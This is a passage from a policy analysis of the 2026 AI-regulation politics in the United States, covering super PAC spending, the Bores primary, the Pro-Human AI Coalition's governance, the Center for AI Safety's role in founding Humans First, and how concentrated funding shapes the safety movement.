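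The super PACs Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked Republicans. Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million against four House Republicans (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026) and $2.5 million against two Republican senators (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). Guardrails began its general-election campaign with $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat. The American Prospect explains that Guardrails can't match the industry's spending, so it tells people who already dislike AI which candidates the industry is paying to elect.

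### The Bores primary in New York

The most expensive AI fight of the year was over a Democratic nomination for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June he came second to Micah Lasher.

Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, while Fortune (2026) gives $27 million, which may include spending by allied groups. By all these counts the safety side spent more, but it lost.

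Encode's Nathan Calvin doesn't think Leading the Future won. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). That may be partly right, but Public First was also advertising for Bores, so nobody can tell how much of his rise came from the backlash.

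The industry may also have ended up worse off. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on data centres. An article on Encode AI's website quotes Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggesting that Leading the Future perhaps should have backed Bores. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". AI safety groups lost a candidate who knew their subject well, but the seat will probably still go to someone who votes for AI rules.

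This primary is a better test of money's effect than most November races because both leading candidates were Democrats, so the national mood towards the parties couldn't favour either of them. But it was only one race, in a very unusual district.

### A joint event and a warning to candidates

Cross-party work continued during the campaign, when the Future of Life Institute organised a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported the day before that the speakers would include Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. The programme also listed the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals.

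Among the speakers, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted Democratic politicians to promise to make safety as important as innovation. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, appealed to both parties. She also said she wouldn't accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on children's online safety.

Sharing a stage doesn't commit anyone to a bill. A letter to both Senate leaders the next day was more specific, asking for compulsory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI (2026)). The signatories included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, progressive groups such as Demand Progress Action, and several AI safety groups. Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which mostly work on other issues, also signed the letter, which says that the most advanced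 AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

On 7 October Guardrails Action, the nonprofit linked to Guardrails Alliance, threatened candidates instead, writing that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The threat is much more frightening for a Democrat than for a Republican. A Republican expects progressive groups to campaign against him anyway and gains little by agreeing to their demands, while a Democrat in a safe seat may fear a challenger from the left.

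### November's results

| Network | What it did | Main general-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed candidates in both parties | Lost its three main competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Ran separate arms for each party | All four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Attacked Republicans | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked four Republicans and a Democrat | All five targets lost |

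These are the races Gage names. The two populist groups had ten different targets between them. Their combined score of 11 out of 11 counts Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who lost to Sherrod Brown, twice because both groups attacked him.

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, which makes a perfect score less impressive. The four networks backed or attacked 15 Republicans in the races Gage names, and 14 of them lost. The Republicans whom Public First supported did almost as badly as those whom Tomorrow Together attacked. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. A forecaster who knew only each candidate's party would have predicted nearly all these results correctly.

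It's also hard to credit Public First with saving the one Republican who survived, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. In Ohio the same industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won anyway. The $2.5 million that Tomorrow Together split between Ohio and Kansas probably made little difference.

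The best evidence that the attacks worked may be the defeat of Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, the only Democrat targeted. His opponent was a democratic socialist, so the swing against Republicans can't explain his loss. But left-wing challengers beat some other established Democrats in 2026 without help from Guardrails.

Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing similar districts. Suppose a Republican whom Tomorrow Together attacked did 10 points worse than in 2024, while Republicans in similar districts without AI advertising did 9 points worse. The advertising might then explain one point, which would decide only a very close race. This comparison could still mislead, because the groups picked opponents who already looked vulnerable.

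Win rates from the primaries have the opposite problem. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held, and that Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. White describes how cryptocurrency groups raise their win rates by giving small amounts to candidates who are certain to win. Their main super PAC claimed a 92% success rate but won only 10 of 18 competitive races.

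After the election, Gage concluded that the safety faction's decision to back Republican candidates had not worked. She's right if the aim was to get those candidates into Congress. But federal AI laws still need Republican votes, so AI safety groups that give up on Republicans because of one bad year would have little chance of passing most of those laws.

Many of the remaining Republicans hold seats that Democrats can't win, so they have more to fear from a primary challenger than from Tomorrow Together. Public First has had some success in Republican primaries. Two of its Texas candidates, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, were forced into runoffs in March (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)) and won them, but lost in November. Candidates like these would now be in Congress if they had run in safer districts.

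## Funders, conveners and sponsored groups

A coalition needs someone to pay its staff, arrange its first meeting and persuade people who dislike each other to attend. The organisations that do this often aren't ordinary members, but they have a good deal of influence over who joins and what the coalition says.

### What outsiders do for a coalition

A foundation has the same influence as an AI company over groups that hope for its next grant, and it can force a group to close by refusing to fund it. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, appealed to the public for donations because the usual donors had turned the group down. He expected it to close within 30 days without new money.

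A convener brings people together and usually writes the first draft of whatever they will sign. Its choice of guests also determines which disagreements come up. A broker carries proposals between groups that distrust each other, and loses power once they start talking directly.

An incubator uses its own staff and money to set up a new group and picks the first leaders. This gives it more control than a funder or convener has, at least early on, because the new group has no members who could object.

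The Future of Life Institute has been a funder, a convener and a broker. It is the largest single funder of PauseAI, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Its staff include a moral theologian who works with churches and an organiser who works with unions, and the event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists both as participants in the New Orleans meeting. The institute can afford this work largely because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

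### How the institute filled the room

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, personally invited people to New Orleans, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. He had already tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan. He spent months talking to Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, who couldn't attend but helped draft the text.

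Guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation both sent people, and neither could decline over the other's attendance. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the institute could point out who was missing.

Emilia Javorsky told The Verge that the institute kept AI companies away because their size and money let them dominate other events. A rich convener can also dominate poorer guests. The institute was about to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, Hardin reports, and many of the organisations attending could never have afforded such a campaign.

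The Declaration's least popular principle won approval from 94% of attendees, or all but about five people if 90 voted. In the institute's own poll of voters, the lowest score was 69%. The two groups may have answered different questions, and three days of conversation probably changed some attendees' minds. Still, a convener that picks its guests can expect more agreement than it would find outside, so the 94% is weak evidence of how a union's members or a church's congregation would vote.

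### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Some of the same people later set up a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its launch announcement, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), came out on 15 September, the day of the institute's assembly with Sanders and Bannon. By mid-November the coalition included more than 60 organisations, according to *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* (Reisman, 2026).

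The Pro-Human AI Coalition has five co-founders. Frank McCourt is the billionaire behind Project Liberty, which wants people to control their own data online. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, and Max Henderson co-founded Ergo Impact. Tomicah Tillemann is the coalition's chief executive. Lara Galinsky, its executive director, went to New Orleans for Project Liberty.

The coalition divides its work into five streams:

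- coordinating state, federal and international policy
- designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"
- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together
- finding messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand for better AI products

Only the policy stream is clearly a policy coalition as this report uses the term. None of the five streams is specifically about catastrophic risk, though a member such as ARI could work on it through the policy stream.

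The steering committee has five members: the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder) and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Three of them also supplied co-founders. Founders normally run a new coalition, but 60 organisations can't all expect these five to represent their views. Before joining, ARI would want to know whether the committee can adopt a position in ARI's name, and what happens if ARI disagrees.

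### Voting, abstaining and leaving

Dwidar lists the usual decision rules in Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*. In a coalition of 60, they would work like this:

| Rule | Votes needed | Members who could be outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 60 | None |
| Two-thirds majority | 40 | 20 |
| Simple majority | 31 | 29 |
| Delegated authority | A leader decides after consulting everyone | None, if the leader judges correctly what each can tolerate |

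Unanimity protects small members, but a large coalition that requires it will seldom act. If each of 60 members has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. With ten members it is 60%. The true figures would be higher because objections tend to overlap. For example, all the unions may dislike the same clause. But drafters will still be tempted to write a text so vague that nobody could object to it.

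Letting members abstain makes it much easier for the coalition to act. If four out of five objectors would rather abstain than block the proposal, each member has only a 1% chance of blocking it, and the coalition of 60 can act about 55% of the time. However, the coalition can then no longer speak for all its members, and a senator's staff may notice which names are missing from the letter.

Majority voting is faster, but it can attach an organisation's name to a policy it voted against. The alliance against preemption had no formal vote, so Encode could welcome the FRONTIER Act while ARI was still asking for major changes. If a majority vote had bound every member, one of them would have had to stay quiet or resign.

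Delegated authority suits urgent decisions, such as how to respond to an amendment that appears the night before a vote. It depends on a leader everyone trusts, and Dwidar notes that organisations with more money and standing are more likely to get leadership positions. She suggests rotating the leadership and giving partners equal roles on important committees.

Dwidar doesn't think any one rule is best, as long as the process is clear and consistent. In her research, coalitions with lasting structures did better than informal ones, which made up about 45% of the total. This may be partly because successful coalitions find it easier to raise money for staff.

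A written right to leave also makes joining less risky. It reduces D, the value of the deals a group gives up by joining, because the group can leave when a good offer comes. But if leaving is too easy, an opponent can split the coalition by making an offer to one member. A reasonable compromise is to let members leave at any time, provided they warn the others before announcing a separate deal.

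### How the Center for AI Safety started Humans First

Humans First is the best-documented case of an AI safety group creating a popular group. The fullest account is *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, in the magazine Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has also given money to the Center for AI Safety.

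Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, covered AI for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. He objected mainly to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First". He didn't believe AI would destroy humanity, but he thought people's fear of it could start a movement. He says he began discussing this that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety.

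In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the new organisation in California. The center lent it start-up money. The plan was a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led the left. Jeremy Ornstein, a former organiser in the climate group Sunrise Movement, worked on strategy. He had attended the New Orleans meeting in January as an employee of the Center for AI Safety.

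The center asked Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI for names of people on the right. Steinhauser had been an organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and he recommended another of its veterans, Amy Kremer. He acted as a broker, since the center had few contacts of its own among such people.

Kremer had led national bus tours for the Tea Party and founded several groups supporting Trump. One of them, Women for America First, organised the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, after which a crowd attacked the Capitol. She helped get the permit and spoke at the rally, but took no part in the attack. She denied that Trump had lost the 2020 election. Steinhauser valued her talent for getting ordinary people to turn out. Her loyalty to Trump was also hard to question, which mattered for a group that wanted to change his mind.

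### Two wings and one message

Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 with a tour of town halls. It asked politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from their big investors.

A Spitfire News reporter who attended one meeting, in a Manhattan church, described a mostly liberal audience and three speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising, with Allen sitting in a back corner. In Florida, Kremer had led a group to the office of the state's House speaker to demand a vote on Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. The bill would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. Critics fear that companies would enforce such rules by collecting identity documents from everyone. Nearly everyone in the Manhattan audience raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them, and the speakers mentioned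 the Florida bill only briefly.

Half an hour into that meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier attacking Humans First. In it, Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer who has advised the advocacy group Innovation Council Action, alleged that effective altruists had built Humans First to sell AI regulation to conservatives and had recruited Allen to make it look authentic. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Sacks's post drew more than 21 million views and that Elon Musk called the article "troubling".

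Schachtel was right about who had incorporated the group. His claim about Allen is weaker, because Allen was campaigning against AI before the talks began and told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged". The center's role was also public by then. Ornstein had told NBC News about it and the loan, and an organiser had given Spitfire News the same answer about the group's origins. But many more people saw Sacks's post than would ever ask an organiser.

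### The split of April 2026

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan had been "a great idea" in theory, but that the left and right work differently and use different language. She also told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust those they work with, and that her supporters and those of the other wing would disagree about Trump.

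Transformer thinks the attacks also played a significant part, since Trump listened to some of the critics and tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. The two explanations fit together, because conservative supporters had more reason to distrust the left wing after Sacks had told millions of people about it.

Allen left because he had wanted a group that belonged to neither side. McCoy also left, after helping to turn the left wing into a separate organisation. Kremer hired six new advisers and staff, several of whom had worked for Trump. One of them, Cathy Latham, had signed documents falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

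The new identity didn't satisfy the critics. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* cited an investigator's finding that Humans First used Action Network, a platform for progressive campaigners. It is fair to ask a group of "grassroots conservatives" about this, though the account may date from the months when the group had a left wing. Berrien also says the group retreated from "America First" to calling itself nonpartisan, but it had called itself nonpartisan first. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar charge. Free-market conservatives had a different complaint. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

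Kremer's defence is still weakest on money. She says Humans First has taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune backs Coefficient Giving, and that the group was already independent when she joined. But people at the Center for AI Safety had gone looking for someone like her, and Coefficient Giving had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. By summer Humans First still hadn't repaid its loan, and Kremer wouldn't say how large it was.

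The conservative version did give AI safety groups something they wanted when it organised the May letter in which Trump's allies asked for compulsory testing. The nonpartisan version would have struggled to get those signatures. But the group has since put much of its effort into data centres, which were never the Center for AI Safety's main concern.

### What the New Jersey protesters knew

In the summer Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres and invited local groups to take part. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched against a site planned by the company CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, a local resident who helped organise the march, learned that day from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand with worries about the group's politics.

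Transformer's reporter found that the protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and that they knew little about Humans First except its name. Humans First hadn't sought them out. They objected to a particular building and used the national event to draw attention to it.

The protesters were certainly real. A senator could conclude from their march that people in Kenilworth don't want a data centre, but not that they want tests for frontier models or support Kremer. Humans First would be misleading its audience if it counted the protesters as supporters of its May letter.

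### Does sponsorship spoil real support?

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised by sponsors as a spontaneous popular one. In his case against building a movement, Leicht argues that even well-meant sponsorship can do harm:

1. Lawmakers treat protest as a sign of wider opinion. They don't need the votes of 5,000 campaigners, but they worry about the much larger number who may feel the same way.
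2. A protest is a weaker sign if a sponsor organised it, because it might have happened even if few other people cared.
3. Opponents will find out about the sponsor.
4. Lawmakers will then suspect other protests on the same subject, including those that nobody sponsored.
5. The public already supports AI regulation, so sponsoring a movement can use up support that existed without it.

In an invented example, a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a district is angry about AI. Without a sponsor, an angry district has a 40% chance of holding a big rally and a calm one has a 5% chance, so a rally should raise the senator's estimate to 89%. With a sponsor paying organisers, the chances of a rally are 80% in an angry district and 50% in a calm one, so a rally should raise the estimate only to 62%. If the senator can't tell whether there was a sponsor and thinks it equally likely either way,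 a rally should raise the estimate to 69%. Unpaid protesters are then 20 points less convincing than they would be if the senator knew they had no sponsor.

But a sponsor can also help in the same example. Most angry districts hold no rally unless someone organises it, and a senator who sees no rally and knows of no sponsor lowers the estimate to 39%. In those districts, a sponsored rally leaves the senator with a more accurate estimate than no rally would, even if the senator discounts it. Sponsorship therefore does the most good where people are angry but disorganised, and the most harm where they have already organised themselves.

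The evidence so far supports the third premise better than the fourth. Critics traced Humans First to its sponsor within weeks of its launch. Some have also tried to discredit other opponents of data centres, as Berrien did with Say NO to Data Centers. But according to Transformer, the criticism of Humans First was mostly confined to social media and private conversations in Washington. It didn't stop voters from rejecting the industry's position in nearly all of November's local ballots, and lawmakers can believe those results even if they suspect that a rally is fake.

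The Tea Party shows why it is risky to rely on calling opponents fake. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, dismissed its protests as astroturf paid for by rich people. Well-funded conservative organisations did help to run the protests, but the anger they drew on was real, and lawmakers who ignored it because of the sponsors made a mistake. In the 2010 elections the Democrats lost 63 House seats and their majority.

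A sponsor that wants to avoid the charge can disclose its role before anyone asks. The Center for AI Safety did this with the Frontier Security Institute, a new body in Washington that will help the Pentagon and intelligence agencies understand advanced AI. The center announced the institute under its own name in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*. Having a sponsor is also less of a risk for an expert institute than for a protest group, because the institute doesn't claim to represent public opinion.

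### A few large sources of money

Philanthropic money for AI safety comes from few donors, with Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute among the largest, so groups that look independent often share one. Each donor's judgement therefore matters a great deal, and critics can easily use the shared funding against the groups. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed that the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years on left-of-centre causes, grants and lobbying. That figure covers far more than AI, but hostile articles about any group linked to the movement tend to cite such numbers.

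A second large pool of money opened in October 2025, when the Omidyar Network (2025) and the MacArthur Foundation launched Humanity AI, through which ten foundations will spend $500 million over five years. Members must make grants in at least one of five areas, which Cheddar's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence* lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. A union or a writers' group fits easily, but a group that works on loss of control would have to describe its work differently or seek funding elsewhere. The money may therefore strengthen that group's allies more than the group itself.

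Ten foundations planned a shared fund, according to Pollard's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence*. An applicant turned down by that fund would have fewer places left to ask than if all ten decided separately. The Omidyar Network also sits on the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee, where a member that hopes for a grant may hesitate to vote against it.

### Many channels or one strategy

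Employees of AI companies will probably be a third source of funding. In *The Flood*, written before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Leicht expected many of them to become very rich and to want safer AI policy. He thought only a handful of organisations in Washington could use their money well, since a political group needs a track record, trusted senior staff and tested messages. He wanted donors to start building many separate organisations immediately.

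His main argument is that politicians can accept help only from people they can defend to their own voters. A conservative might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one from the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would avoid anyone close to an AI company. Separate organisations could argue for the same safety rules to each of them, and would also be harder to attack. If all the money goes through one network, opponents know which network to target, and both sides end up spending in the same districts, as Public First and Leading the Future did in the Bores primary.

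The case for consolidation is that money works best when one organisation with a clear strategy spends it where it has the most effect. Good political staff are also scarce, as Leicht admits, and spreading them over ten groups could leave all ten weak. The groups might also contradict each other in front of Congress. Leicht wouldn't mind this, because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, and a united movement might pass the wrong one. He also doubts that more money helps much once a group has made politicians care, because winning elections then depends on bigger issues.

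Humans First is a discouraging example of a separate channel. Critics treated it as a front for the people who had started it, even though it had its own name and a conservative chair and staff. The Bull Moose Project similarly claimed that donors had hired the movement's Republican lobbyists for "cover". New organisations will look independent only if their leaders can say no to the donors, and Leicht accepts that funders would have to give up control over tactics.

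On balance, he seems right about lobbying, where separate groups leave someone free to negotiate and none of them has to pose as a grassroots movement. For grassroots work, his argument about astroturfing is a reason for donors to be slower to create new organisations and more willing to support those that people have already built.

### Encode and the value of a real constituency

Leicht's favourite example is Encode. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computer assessments of each defendant's risk. Encode grew into a network of young people concerned about AI. It is hard to call it an invention of AI safety donors, because it was campaigning on AI before most of them took an interest in popular politics.

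Leicht thinks a group like this can draw on its constituency's credibility without exposing other organisations to blame, as long as people don't see it mainly as an AI safety group. Encode is now more likely to be seen that way because it has sponsored frontier AI laws. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed it, partly to find out whether Elon Musk was funding its work. Encode said he wasn't, and having a real constituency gave it a good answer to the suspicion, though it hadn't prevented it.

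Encode's claim to speak for young people is still weaker than a union's claim to speak for teachers, who can vote their leaders out. One way to judge such a claim is to see what members do without being paid. Humans in Control (2026), a cross-party group that Vael Gates founded in January, proposes a similar test for itself. Its paid staff train volunteers to recruit their own teams, and the test is whether those teams keep going without close direction from staff. The group says it is too early to tell.

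The group accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This stops Dario Amodei from buying influence over it, but the group could still depend on Anthropic's share price, because an engineer's donation may also come from Anthropic shares.
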